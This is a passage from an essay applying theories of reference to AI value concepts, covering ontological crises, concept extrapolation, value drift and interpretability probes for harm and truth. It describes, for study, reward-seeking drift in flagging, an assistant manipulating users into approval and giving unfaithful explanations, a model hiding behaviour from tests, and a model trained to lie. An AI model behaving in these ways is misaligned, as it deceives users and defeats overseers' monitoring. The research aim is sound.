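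Hao's own proposal starts from a 1774 experiment in which the chemist Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas five or six times better than ordinary air for breathing and burning. Priestley called it "dephlogisticated air", thinking that things burned so well in it because it contained no phlogiston and could absorb a lot. The description was wrong, but Hao thinks Priestley was talking about oxygen when he pointed at the jar, because he had isolated oxygen and the same procedure still produces it. On this view, a description that includes the experimental conditions can stay true even when scientists abandon the theory around it.

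Not everyone agrees with these verdicts. Ladyman (2009), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, argues that some central terms of phlogiston theory can count as referring. Lewowicz (2009) argues that "phlogiston" itself referred to a "fire matter" that Antoine Lavoisier kept but renamed "caloric". That may be right about what Lavoisier intended, but physicists have since given up caloric too, so it is hard to see what "phlogiston" could have referred to.

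Hao's proposal about unobservable things in science also gives a useful test for value concepts. Suppose the care-home system's theory of wellbeing is badly wrong, but staff have used its reports to find residents with untreated pain, and those residents ate and slept better after treatment. Whatever theory the system later adopts, it can still identify the condition that improved, which is a reason to treat its old concept like "dephlogisticated air". If interventions guided by the concept had changed nothing but the staff's ticks, "phlogiston" would be the better comparison.

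For the diamond maximizer, Arbital considers two ways to find diamond in a new model, and they correspond closely to the two theories of reference. The agent could search for whatever matches a description, such as things that each bond to four similar things in a tetrahedral pattern, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Both methods might still work after the agent discovers quarks, but either might match several things. For example, a glass imitation also causes pictures that people label "diamond".

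A theory of reference can't predict what the original agent will do. An externalist could say that the agent's number 6 referred to carbon all along, because the programmers who introduced it had contact with carbon. The agent would still spend its time on the imagined universe outside the computer, because that is where it looks for 6s. Nor does the descriptivist view that 6 refers to nothing imply that the agent will stop. Pärnpuu calls this kind of goal warrantless, and gives the example of a system told to find its owner's sister when he has none. The system might give up, search forever or bring home somebody who roughly fits.

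### Jade and Newton's mass

An ontology can also change by splitting one kind of thing into two. Until the 1860s, "jade" seemed to name a single kind of stone, but it covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a description of jade's look and feel fixed the word's reference, the split didn't change that reference, because both minerals fit the description. If samples and their hidden structure fixed it, the reference is unclear, because the samples had two structures. The word might have referred to both minerals, or only to whichever one made up most of the samples.

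The philosopher Joseph LaPorte argues that the meaning of "jade" was open at this point. Speakers made it more precise by applying the word to both minerals, but their earlier usage hadn't required them to. If he is right, they could not have learned from mineralogy what "jade" had referred to.

Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) gave a more exact account of such cases. Physicists after Einstein distinguished proper mass, which does not depend on an object's speed, from relativistic mass, which grows with speed. As Devitt summarises the argument, Newtonians used "mass" for neither one in particular, and the word partially referred to both. An airliner's relativistic mass exceeds its proper mass by less than one part in a trillion, so nobody had needed to choose between the two. At 80% of the speed of light, an object's relativistic mass is two thirds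 greater than its proper mass.

"Harm" in the harm-labelling system could partially refer to both causing distress and setting back somebody's interests, since the same acts did both in nearly all of its 50,000 training cases. A beating would be harmful on either reading. The carer who took over a cheerful old man's life would have done harm only on the reading that concerns interests. The system's answer of "no harm" would then be neither correct nor mistaken by its own standard. We miss this possibility if we assume that the concept must refer to either harm or distress.

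Partial reference differs from uncertainty. If you don't know which of two boxes contains a prize, it makes sense to weigh them by their probabilities, as de Blanc's map weighs the old cells. But if "mass" refers partly to each of two quantities, no further fact about Newtonians would show which one they meant. Arbital recommends that a system facing several matches ask its programmers instead of pursuing a probabilistic mixture. This is sensible, but the system must then identify its programmers in the new ontology. If its old definition of a programmer mentioned carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it has the same trouble translating "programmer".

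The programmers' answer may also be a moral decision. Once the diamond maximizer's ontology includes neutrons, it must either count or exclude carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier. Arbital compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, which have some of the mental abilities we value in people but lack recursive language. We could know every fact about their brains and still have to decide whether they count as persons in the moral sense.

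Pärnpuu argues that these problems vary greatly in difficulty and that researchers shouldn't treat them as one. Sometimes a law connects the two ontologies, as when physicists identify heat with the motion of molecules. Pain is harder, because very different brain states can realise it in a human and a chimpanzee. The hardest case is a change such as the one from Newton to Einstein, where the two theories' concepts don't match. Pärnpuu doubts that logic and more observations could solve this problem, and thinks the agent would have to understand the theories behind the concepts. This conclusion is less discouraging now than it was in 2016, because language models can explain how Newton's and Einstein's concepts of mass relate. However, they could do this without settling which quantity someone's goal should refer to.

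### Rescuing the utility function

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes that if something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should by default value that other thing in the same way. His example is people who value warmth in the world for its own sake, as you might want your friends to be happy even when you aren't there. When scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles, these people imagine particles bouncing around and find none of the loveliness they see in warmth. Some of them despair, concluding that the universe contains no heat.

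Yudkowsky thinks someone who learns what warmth is made of should conclude that their bath water is as warm as it ever was. The same advice applies to things we actually value. Someone who learns that happiness involves neurons firing has no reason to care less about happiness.

The entry presents the rule as a recommendation, but under the causal theory of reference it seems to be a factual claim about reference. If "warmth" always referred to the motion of particles, then people who valued warmth already valued that motion, and those who despair at the discovery are confused. On a descriptivist view, what "warmth" refers to depends on the description people associate with it. If that description includes "a basic quality with no parts", nothing fits it, and anyone who still values hot baths has adopted a slightly different value.

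But continuity of reference isn't enough to justify the rule. Suppose you treasure a painting because you think your grandmother made it, and then learn that she bought it in a shop. "That painting" still refers to the same canvas, but you may reasonably stop treasuring it. Whether you should keep caring about something depends on why you cared, which a theory of reference doesn't cover. So Yudkowsky is right to call the rule a recommendation, even for people who accept the causal theory.

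The case for a recommendation becomes clearer when a concept splits. Suppose these people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing, "warmth". They then discover that chilli peppers are not hot in the physicist's sense, so "warmth" covered two different phenomena. They could go on valuing both, or decide that one had only seemed to matter because they had confused it with the other. The rule doesn't determine which option they should take, and neither does their old concept. They have to decide, like speakers who learn that jade is two minerals.

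The rule also has an exception for theories built on a factual mistake. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and came to think that this fluid made warmth good. Once they learned that caloric doesn't exist, they should go back to the feeling about warmth that they had before they adopted the theory, rather than look for the nearest thing to caloric and value that. Similarly, someone who thought that "good" meant "what God wants" and then lost their faith could return to the moral feelings that the theory was meant to explain.

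It is hard to say how far back to go. The entry points out that many people came to oppose slavery partly because they believed that God had created all souls equal. If they were wrong about souls, discarding every moral theory with a factual mistake in its history might mean discarding the belief that everyone has rights. The distinction between moral reactions and moral theories is also hard to apply to a language model, because it learned both from the same texts. It may have no earlier feelings to return to.

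Yudkowsky admits that consistency can't justify the rule, because an agent that has lost all interest in warmth is as consistent as one that values the motion of particles. His argument is meant for someone who is still confused and has to choose which of these agents to become. People have some protection if they choose badly, because someone who decides that warmth is worthless will still enjoy a warm bath and may change their mind. A program that had edited out its interest in warmth would have nothing left to correct the mistake.

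### Concept extrapolation

We can face the same choice without any new theory of what things are made of. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of death. Before the twentieth century, doctors could define death as the heart stopping, because people whose hearts stopped also became permanently unresponsive and their brains began to decay. Surgeons can now stop a patient's heart, and the patient may be walking the next day. A police robot that used the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for killing their patients.

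Franklin and colleagues call this model splintering. They argue that outside mathematics, human concepts refer to collections of features that usually occur together, and that a concept splinters when those features stop occurring together. If the concept is part of a system's goal, the goal splinters as well. As a remedy, they propose concept extrapolation, which means extending the concept to the new circumstances while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

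The diagnosis fits the carer's case well, because the carer separated distress from the losses that usually came with it. It also explains why changes of environment and ontology cause similar problems. According to Pärnpuu, Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the work on concept extrapolation, had earlier argued that an AI that behaves well in training but badly elsewhere is going through an ontological crisis, because features it relied on have disappeared.

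"As much of its meaning as possible" is harder to apply. Doctors mostly settled on brain death, which kept the connection between death and permanent loss of the person but dropped the connection with the heart. That seems right because of what matters to us about death. A system that counted how many features it preserved might have kept the heartbeat, which was easier to detect and part of the explicit definition. Franklin and colleagues recommend that developers keep training systems after release and test them on data that differ widely from the training data. This would help developers notice that a concept had splintered, but they would still have to tell the system which part of its meaning to keep.

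### Could a method extend our concepts safely by itself?

Ideally, a system would know how to extend a concept without our help. One argument suggests that any method that could do this with a guarantee of safety would be implausibly powerful. It concerns yes-or-no questions such as "is the diamond in the vault?". There is an easy set of cases, which people can recognise and in which they always answer correctly. The method learns only from cases in this set, and it has two properties:

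- It never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may answer "no" when the true answer is "yes".
- It answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Since every "yes" is correct, people can add the new "yes" cases to the easy set and run the method again, which gives them at least one more "yes" case to add. The method reads the internal calculations of a model that predicts events, so at each round they may need to train a new model whose calculations contain something useful. If they can always find one, the process could continue until the easy set covers every case. The result would be an oracle, which answers the question correctly in every case, built from a small number of simple examples. Nobody has shown that the process would get that far, and the argument has not produced a formal contradiction.

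People often extend concepts according to what they want from them. Suppose a paragliding club distinguishes licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, and an expert arrives from a country with a different licensing system. The organisers can treat the visitor as licensed or not, and both choices are consistent with how they have used the word. Their choice depends on whether they care more about safety or the law. A method that made such choices correctly would need to know what people value, and it is hard to see how it could have learned that from examples about diamonds in vaults.

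Externalists have a partial answer. On Putnam's view, the world determined what "water" covered before anyone knew what water was made of. The method could rely on the world in the same way wherever a concept follows a real division in nature, but not in the cases of the visiting pilot or jade.

The case of a mirror-imaged dog is meant to show how easily a method could go wrong. A robot surgeon finds a plan that turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works perfectly. But the molecules of living things have a handedness, and food on Earth has the wrong handedness for this dog, so it starves. The owner asked only whether the dog would be healthy. Asking whether it would be able to eat would have revealed the problem. A vet who had never heard of molecular handedness would examine the dog, find nothing wrong and tick "healthy", much as the care-home staff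 ticked "well" for residents in hidden pain.

Moving the dog across the room or turning it around is also a simple geometric change, and doesn't harm it. Mirroring a diamond is harmless too, because nothing we want from a diamond depends on its handedness. So a method for identifying which changes matter seems to require information about what we care about in dogs and diamonds.

Critics of the argument reply that the method doesn't have to answer every question. It could label a case "ambiguous" when it is too strange, such as when somebody has taken the diamond apart and rebuilt it molecule by molecule. A system that plans ahead could then choose only plans for which the answer is a clear "yes", and never settle the others. The critics add that each round of the argument assumes more than it appears to. The claim that you can always find a useful predictor is plausible while the cases have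 clear answers, but much less plausible once they include cases where the meaning of the question is disputed.

The proponents answer that a method must understand our values to stop at the right point. This seems too strong, because a method can stop early without identifying exactly where the trouble begins. It could reject any case that involves a kind of change absent from its examples, and would then reject the mirror-imaged dog without any information about digestion. It would also reject the mirror-imaged diamond, and probably many useful plans.

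The argument also depends heavily on the guarantee that a "yes" is never wrong. If each round had an independent 1% chance of adding a false "yes", the chance of at least one after 100 rounds would be about 63%, and the method would use it as a correct example in later rounds. So a method with a realistic error rate wouldn't become an oracle, and developers would have to limit how far it extends a concept before people check the results.

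Leaving cases unanswered works best when the system can choose a different plan. A surgical system that isn't sure whether a mirror-imaged dog would be healthy can perform an ordinary operation instead. A care-home system often has no such option. If it can't tell whether "well" applies to a resident who smiles, eats little and says nothing hurts, it can call a doctor. But if there are fifty such residents and one doctor, somebody has to decide whom the doctor sees first.

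## When is a change in a value concept drift, and when is it correction?

Developers can train a system on how people settle hard cases, which may change its value concepts even if its ontology stays the same. Some of these changes are corrections and others are value drift (a change over time in what a system's value concepts pick out or in what it pursues), but the two can look identical from the outside.

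Suppose a language model reads care-home records and flags cases of harm. In January it reads about the carer who cut a cheerful old man off from his friends and took over his decisions, and it raises no flag. The company keeps training the model, and in June it flags the same case. At least three things could have happened:

- The model learned what isolation does to people over the years. "Harm" refers to the same thing as in January, and the model has a new belief about it.
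- The company rewrote its guidelines so that "harm" means anything that calls for an inspector's visit, and the model's word now refers to that.
- The model's concept of harm and its opinion of the carer are the same as before, but managers have started to reward flags, and the model now aims at the reward.

Only a change of belief can be a correction in the strict sense, because a correction requires a standard that the old answer failed to meet and that still applies. But new beliefs can be false. If the model has also begun to flag doctors who give patients upsetting diagnoses, it may have made a mistake about what is harmful, without any drift in its concept of harm. A change of referent can still be an improvement if the old concept was poor.

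### How far can a description change?

On simple descriptivism, a large enough change in the model's description changes what the concept refers to. Suppose the model has ten beliefs about what it calls "harm". Four fit both causing distress and setting back somebody's interests, four fit only distress, and two fit only setbacks. Eight beliefs fit distress and six fit setbacks, so "harm" refers to causing distress. The model then reads a case history and replaces a belief that fits only distress with one that fits only setbacks, so seven beliefs fit each candidate. After one more such replacement, eight beliefs fit setbacks and six fit distress, so "harm" refers to setting back interests.

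On this view, the model was right in January that the carer did no harm and is right in June that he did, so it has not corrected a mistake. But it made both changes in response to the same sort of evidence, and it would be natural to say that it was learning about harm throughout.

Schroeter and Schroeter (2016), in *Semantic Deference versus Semantic Coordination*, object to a stricter view, on which two thoughts share a concept only if the thinker associates exactly the same criterion with both. They argue that successful inquiry would then often change the concept. Someone who gave up a false assumption about arthritis might no longer be able to contradict their earlier opinion, because the two opinions would involve different concepts.

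Deferring to experts doesn't remove the problem, because people change their minds about which experts to trust. The criterion "whatever the experts call an elm" stays the same while the experts learn, but it changes whenever people change which experts they trust. If the model's concept of harm were "whatever inspectors would call harm", learning that some inspectors take bribes would give it a new concept.

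### Whales and meat

Externalists can hold that a subject stays the same while opinions about it change. *The Importance of Concepts* (Sawyer, 2018) compares two words whose meanings changed. "Meat" once meant food in general, so people who called bread a form of meat were right, and we don't disagree with them when we say that bread isn't meat. People once used "whale" for a kind of very large fish. They were wrong that whales are fish, and we disagree with them when we say that whales are mammals.

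Sawyer explains this by separating a word's meaning from the concept it expresses. The meaning is the description that a community would settle on after full discussion, given what its most competent speakers know at the time. The concept depends on which things in the world speakers are related to, whatever they believe about those things. The meaning of "whale" changed, but speakers were related to whales all along, so the concept stayed the same. Sawyer accepts the odd consequence that the old meaning of "whale" probably applied to nothing, since no whale is a fish.

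Sawyer's moral example is rape, which people once denied could happen within marriage. Sawyer holds that nonconsensual sex within marriage was rape all along, and that the change in usage corrected a misunderstanding of what rape is. If the subject had changed instead, as it did with "meat", the people who denied this would have been right about what they were discussing, which is hard to accept.

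The model's new answer about the carer could be a correction of this kind. But someone could defend the flags on upsetting diagnoses in the same way, and Sawyer leaves for later work how to tell a better understanding of one subject from a shift of attention to a related one. For whales, we can point to animals that people had been looking at for centuries, whereas for harm we would have to show that in January the model was already related to setbacks, and not only to distress.

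### Keeping track of a topic

Schroeter and Schroeter favour another account of what makes two thoughts concern the same thing. When you remember yesterday's worry about your arthritis, it seems to you to be about the same ailment you are thinking of now, without your comparing criteria to check. The same thing happens between people in conversation. If somebody you trust tells you that doctors are not experts on arthritis, you take the remark to be about arthritis, even though you had always relied on doctors to say who has it.

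On this account, causal links of this sort join thoughts into a shared tradition, and by default the whole tradition has a single referent. People can then reject almost any particular belief about arthritis and still be talking about arthritis. The nearest equivalent for the model is probably that its June version developed from its January version through small updates, and that it treats old records about "harm" as relevant to what it now calls "harm". By default, both versions would then refer to the same thing, and anyone who claimed that the referent had changed would have to give a reason.

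This presumption is generous, however, because a thousand small updates could take a concept from wellbeing to docility without breaking the chain. Schroeter and Schroeter allow that some cases defeat the presumption, such as "Madagascar", which came to name the island through a mistake. They leave open exactly when it fails, which is hard to determine for a system that changes gradually.

### Slow switching

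A variant of Twin Earth also defeats the presumption. PhilPapers' *Externalism and Slow Switching* describes a version in which somebody moves Oscar from Earth to Twin Earth without his knowledge. Just after the move, his word "water" still refers to H2O, so he is mistaken when he points at a river of XYZ and says "water". Externalists often hold that after he has spent enough time among Twin Earth's rivers and people, his word refers to XYZ and the same remark is true.

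Something similar could happen to a model that keeps learning after release. It might move from a care home where doctors examine the residents to one where staff record only who is quiet. If it calls a sedated man "well" on its first day there, it is wrong. After ten years in which only quietness has affected its training, an externalist could say that the model's word "well" now refers to quietness, and so the model is right. Its answers may not have changed, so a developer who monitored only those could miss the shift. A model that also kept learning from writing from outside the home would be better protected, because other people's use of "well" would still help determine what its word refers to.

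Oscar can't detect the change by reflection. If you told him he had been moved but not when, he couldn't work out whether last year's thoughts were about H2O or XYZ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes a dispute over whether such cases make externalism incompatible with knowing your own thoughts. Jackman, in *Externalism, metasemantic contextualism, and self-knowledge*, argues that the problem disappears if what fixes reference also depends on context. Whoever is right, a model's assurance that it means the same by "harm" as it did last year is weak evidence, because the model would probably give the same assurance after a switch.

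It is also unclear what happens to the old concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, the default interpretation is that the new concept replaces it, but Burge and others think Oscar could keep the old concept and acquire a second one, even if he couldn't tell them apart. Similarly, if training leaves a model's old representation in place beside a new one, developers may be able to bring the old one back into use.

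### Changing a concept on purpose

Oscar's word changed its referent by accident, but people also change what words refer to deliberately. Haslanger (2019), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, distinguishes two ways to improve, or ameliorate, a concept. Epistemic amelioration gives us a better grasp of what the concept already covers, as when we learn that poverty takes different forms at different ages and in different places. Semantic amelioration changes what the concept covers. Critics object that changing what a concept covers replaces the concept rather than improving it.

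Haslanger answers this question with the example of the metre. Scientists have set its length at least six times since 1798, using different devices, and this changed the length slightly. It would be strange to conclude that each change replaced the concept of a metre with a new one.

Marriage is a more controversial example. Perhaps "marriage" once referred only to unions between a man and a woman. Same-sex couples then began to live in ways that served some of the social functions of marriage, and people extended the concept to them. Haslanger argues that it could still be the same concept, because it keeps its place in the social system. She presents this as a coherent possibility without insisting that it happened, and she deliberately gives no rule for deciding when to make such a change.

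Keeping the same role in a system does little to protect a value concept from drift. In the care homes, a "harm" flag brings an inspector. If the company gradually redefined harm as whatever could damage its reputation, the flag would still bring an inspector. Haslanger could reply that a thing's function depends on which system we want to explain. Bees are pollinators in corn farming and producers in honey farming. On this view, the redefined flag no longer does its job in a system for protecting residents. That seems right, but we chose that system because we care about the residents, so the test relies on a value judgement we had already made.

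López García (2025), in *A step toward dynamic externalism*, proposes a test for technical terms, whose meanings experts can change. A new use continues the old subject if it shares cases with the old use and serves the same or closely related aims. The overlap in cases presumably doesn't have to be complete, since López García allows a subject to survive when experts exclude some cases, as astronomers excluded Pluto from the planets. Flagging the carer's case passes this test because it adds to the old cases and serves the old aim of protecting residents. Defining harm as damage to the company's reputation fails because it serves a different aim, even if most of the old cases still count.

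López García calls a new use of a concept a standby proposal while experts have neither adopted nor discarded it. For decades, a definition of the kilogram based on a physical object coexisted with one based on Planck's constant, which became official on 20 May 2019. A model could treat its own new uses of a concept as standby proposals. It would report that the carer's case counts as harm on a wider definition, but keep using the narrower one until people decided. This would guard against unannounced changes in what a concept refers to, but it is unclear whose decision should count for "harm".

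### "The Specification Trap"

A value word might also come to refer to something different because AI changes the world in which people use it. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that any fixed statement of values, whether a reward function or a list of principles, will fit poorly with the situations a capable system creates. On this view, retraining on new data that uses the old categories doesn't solve the problem, because the categories themselves change meaning.

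In one example, an assistant learns to be transparent, which at the time means explaining its reasoning clearly. It later becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. In another example, an assistant learns to get users' explicit approval before it takes important actions. Training also encourages it to cultivate users' trust, because trusting users are easier to assist. Users grow attached to it and approve actions they would otherwise have refused. Spizzirri concludes that "transparency" and "consent" have each split into two concepts, and that the original training could not distinguish them because the distinction did not yet exist.

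These examples seem to show changes in application, not in reference. People knew long before AI that a clear explanation can be false, and that approval obtained by manipulation isn't genuine consent. If "consent" already excluded manipulated approval, its meaning hasn't changed, and the assistant has found a new way of failing to get consent. If the assistant's own concept covered only explicit approval, that concept hasn't changed either. The assistant has obtained explicit approval, a surface feature of consent, without obtaining consent. A split in meaning would be more plausible if earlier usage of "consent" had been neutral between the two readings, as Newtonians' use of "mass" was, but it wasn't neutral.

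AI could still change what "consent" refers to, but more slowly. If millions of people came to call any click on an "approve" button consent, and later models learned the word from their writing, the result would resemble Oscar's switch. Spizzirri's practical warning also holds, because however we describe the manipulation, we could not detect it from more records of which buttons users clicked.

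Spizzirri sees the danger in closure, the point at which a specification stops updating from the process it governs, and recommends systems that keep revising their value concepts as they engage with people's moral discussion. Such a system would change constantly, but Spizzirri leaves open how to tell healthy development from drift.

### The battery indicator

Part of an answer may lie in how a sign stays connected to what it is about. When a laptop's battery indicator reads 84%, it means that the program drawing the text received the number 84, that the battery's controller calculated 84, and that the battery is about 84% charged. The reading rarely differs from the number the program received, but noise, a bad sensor or an ageing battery can make it differ from the actual charge. It stays accurate because the designers built in ways to compensate for these problems. In AI safety research,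 one name for keeping a sign connected in this way is reference maintenance, and on one view a system is autonomous to the extent that it can do this itself.

Suppose the battery held 50 watt-hours when it was new and holds 40 now. You charge it fully and use 20. The battery is half full, but an indicator that still assumes a capacity of 50 will show 60%, and the laptop will switch off while the screen still shows 20%. A better indicator remeasures the capacity from time to time and adjusts its calculation, because its rule has to change for it to keep showing how full the battery is.

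A value concept can lose its referent even if the concept doesn't change. If a model judges residents' wellbeing by their appetite, and a new drug makes every resident hungry, the model has to revise its rule to keep tracking wellbeing.

The compensating mechanisms also provide a standard of correctness, because an indicator is broken when it no longer shows what the mechanisms are there to preserve. By this standard, a care-home model that revises its reports when a doctor finds hidden pain is maintaining a connection to wellbeing. If it revises them only to match the staff's ticks, it is maintaining a connection to the ticks. Maintenance can therefore keep the wrong referent stable, and it doesn't fix the system's aim.

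### What an observer could measure

Unlike Oscar, developers can keep a copy of the January model and run it beside the June version. To test for a change of belief, they could give the January copy the evidence that the June version has learned. Suppose the January copy flags 10 out of 100 cases of isolation as harm and the June version flags 80. The developers show the January copy studies of what later happened to isolated people, written without the word "harm" or other value words. If it then flags 75, new information probably explains most of the difference. If it flags 12, the cause is probably something else, although the January copy may just be worse at using evidence. They can also reverse the test by telling the June version that the studies were fabricated. If the change was in belief, most of the new flags should disappear.

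If a concept's referent changes, different facts should affect the model's answers. The developers can test this by varying one detail of a case at a time, such as whether the man is upset, whether he still sees his friends, or whether a journalist has heard about him. If the answer used to depend on his distress and now depends on the journalist, a new factual belief is unlikely to explain the change when both versions of the model make the same predictions about the man's life. The model could still have a new moral belief about the same subject, as the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment suggests.

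For an externalist, tests on the model alone can't show whether the change is drift or correction. The observer would also need the training records, to see whether the labels since January depended on residents' actual condition or only on how they looked.

A change of aim should create a gap between what the model predicts and what it does. The developers could ask both versions which residents a doctor will find worse off in a year, making clear that no flag or reward depends on the answer. If the predictions match, but the June version flags many more cases when flags earn a reward, its aim has probably changed while its concept has not. A model that recognised the test could hide the gap, so it would help to examine the model's internals as well. Spizzirri proposes checking whether the causal pathways from a model's value representations to its choice of actions stay stable over time,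 but adds that current methods can't measure this in the most advanced models.

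## Do today's models track more than surface features?

Researchers can't yet trace how values lead to actions in the most advanced systems, but they can examine smaller models with public weights and alter parts of these models to see what changes. They can also train a model on one kind of case and test it on another. These experiments are most informative when two hypotheses about a learned concept predict different results.

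### Moral content, or the word "morally"?

Suppose you give a language model the unfinished sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", and you find a part of the network that affects whether it continues with "justified" or "wrong". That part might respond specifically to morality, but Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) point out in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* that it could instead respond to any judgement of conduct, or just to the word "morally".

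To separate these possibilities, the study uses pairs of short phrases that differ by a word or two. One moral pair is "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". A second group of pairs involves prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), manners, taste or evidence, and a third is descriptive and involves no judgment of anyone's conduct. Five annotators who didn't know the study's purpose rated 242 pairs. A pair was kept only if at least four annotators agreed on which version was better and on whether the difference was moral, a matter of some other norm, or neither. This left 227 pairs, of which 80 were moral, 107 involved other norms and 40 were descriptive.

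Liga and colleagues gave the pairs to 14 open-weight models, once ending in "is morally" and once in just "is". They focused on attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier words to later ones. They had already used a separate set of pairs to pick the ten heads in each model that seemed most specific to moral prompts. For each new pair, they ran the model on the worse phrase while replacing one head's output with its output from the better phrase, and measured how much the answer shifted. They repeated this for every head to calculate the ten heads' share of the total effect.

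If those heads specialised in morality, their share should be larger on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. Across the 14 models, the ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. The models also used these heads when judging 400 scenarios that the researchers hadn't written. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3%.

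The ten heads had as large a share when the prompt left out "morally" and the phrases were "Winning the raffle at the village fair" and "Losing the raffle at the village fair", where nobody's conduct is in question. This rules out the hypotheses that the heads are specific to morality or only detect the word "morally". They seem to do something more general.

The results for features were different. A feature is a pattern that a tool called a sparse autoencoder extracts from a network's internal state, and researchers often name features after the concepts they seem to represent. The features that had separated moral from neutral prompts mostly responded to the word "morally". They were 70 to 99% as active on descriptive phrases such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as on moral phrases. Without the word, their activity on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33% of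 its earlier level. Anyone who tested them only on moral sentences ending in "morally" would have mistaken a response to the word for a response to a moral concept.

However, the models do have information about which norm is relevant. Liga and colleagues showed them five example sentences, then asked them to complete phrases ending in "is a matter of". Depending on the model, the norm chosen by the annotators got the highest probability 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers also wrote 23 "twins", such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. Both phrases are about cars and safety, but only the first is mainly a moral matter. A classifier trained on the models' internal states for the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90% of the time, so the models don't sort these cases by topic alone.

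This information had only a small effect on verdicts. In seven of the eight smaller models that Liga and colleagues tested this way, removing the direction that encoded it weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2 to 11%. A model can therefore represent that something is a moral matter while judging it mostly through more general mechanisms.

We can't tell from the 227 pairs whether the models represent what is moral or what most people would call moral. The annotators agreed about nearly all of the pairs, and the study excluded the rest. That was sensible for its purpose, but the two concepts differ only where people's judgements are wrong, as when the care-home staff ticked "well" for residents who were hiding pain. The models were also small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and completed raw text instead of answering in a conversation. The pattern was similar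 across that range, which is some reason to expect it in larger models, but the leading systems are far more capable.

### Do probes for harm survive new data?

An easier way to look for a concept is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that probes on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, detected harmful content with F1 scores of 83 to 99% on three benchmarks. (The F1 score penalises both missed cases and false alarms.) The paper concludes that safety-relevant information is already present in the model's activations. That may be true, but a probe could also get a high score by detecting alarming words.

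Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this by running probes on new collections of requests. The probes were over 98% accurate on requests like those used in training, but their accuracy fell sharply on the new collections. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B fell from 99.4% accuracy on familiar requests to 0.5% on HarmBench, a set of malicious requests, so it missed almost all of them.

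The researchers then kept the form of malicious requests but replaced the harmful content, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three models and four collections, the probes classified only 8 to 37% of the altered requests as harmless. When the researchers also rephrased the harmless requests so that they no longer sounded like the malicious ones, accuracy on two of the collections rose to between 83 and 100%. The probes had learned phrasing, and simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original data without access to a language model's internals.

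This is strong evidence that these probes didn't detect harm, but weak evidence about whether the models represented it. A probe also learns from examples, so it has the same problem as the harm-labelling system. If harmless and malicious requests come from collections written in different styles, the probe can separate them by style alone, and its training doesn't require it to use anything else.

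A better test uses examples whose wording doesn't reveal the answer. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on prompts such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Tsatsos then tested each probe on a type of prompt left out of its training, using AUC as the measure. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best classifier that used only the text.

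That rules out mere keyword detection, because the alarming words appeared in both classes. But on prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes seem to track both harm and the appearance of harm. The models may have a better concept of harm than these probes detected, since Tsatsos trained the probes on only 450 prompts.

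Tsatsos also applied each probe, unchanged, to two models that developers had made by training the original one further. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC changed by no more than 0.027 on the original type of prompt. A model's internal encoding of a distinction can therefore change considerably while the model still sorts nearly the same cases together. Developers who measured only the rotation might report value drift where there was none.

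### Truth, and what sounds true

Truth is a useful comparison for value concepts because researchers can usually establish which statements are true without settling a moral question. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement, including definitions, facts about the world and descriptions of ethical behaviour. A probe trained on one kind generally worked on the other four. But the probes did little better than chance when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, or when a prompt told it to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against the instruction.

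When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the kinds of data together, it performed well on all of them. The model therefore had a general representation of truth, which the narrower probes had missed. So when a probe fails on new data, we can conclude that it doesn't measure the general concept, but not that the model has only narrow ones.

A model can have a general representation without using it. When Ying and colleagues pushed a model's activations along the general direction, its answers got slightly worse. Pushing along the narrower directions made it more confident in correct answers.

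*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can appear to measure truth when it might be measuring something else. In the paper's game, a model receives a secret bit, either 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same. If you train one probe to detect the true bit and another to detect the required answer, using only these conversations, their labels are identical and training produces the same probe.

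In conversations with rivals, the two labels, the truth and the required answer, are always opposites. If a probe's AUC is a against the truth, it is therefore 1 − a against the required answer. Jayabahu rewarded the model Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. On these rival conversations, the probe trained on ally conversations had an AUC of 0.006 against the truth, and so 0.994 against the required answer.

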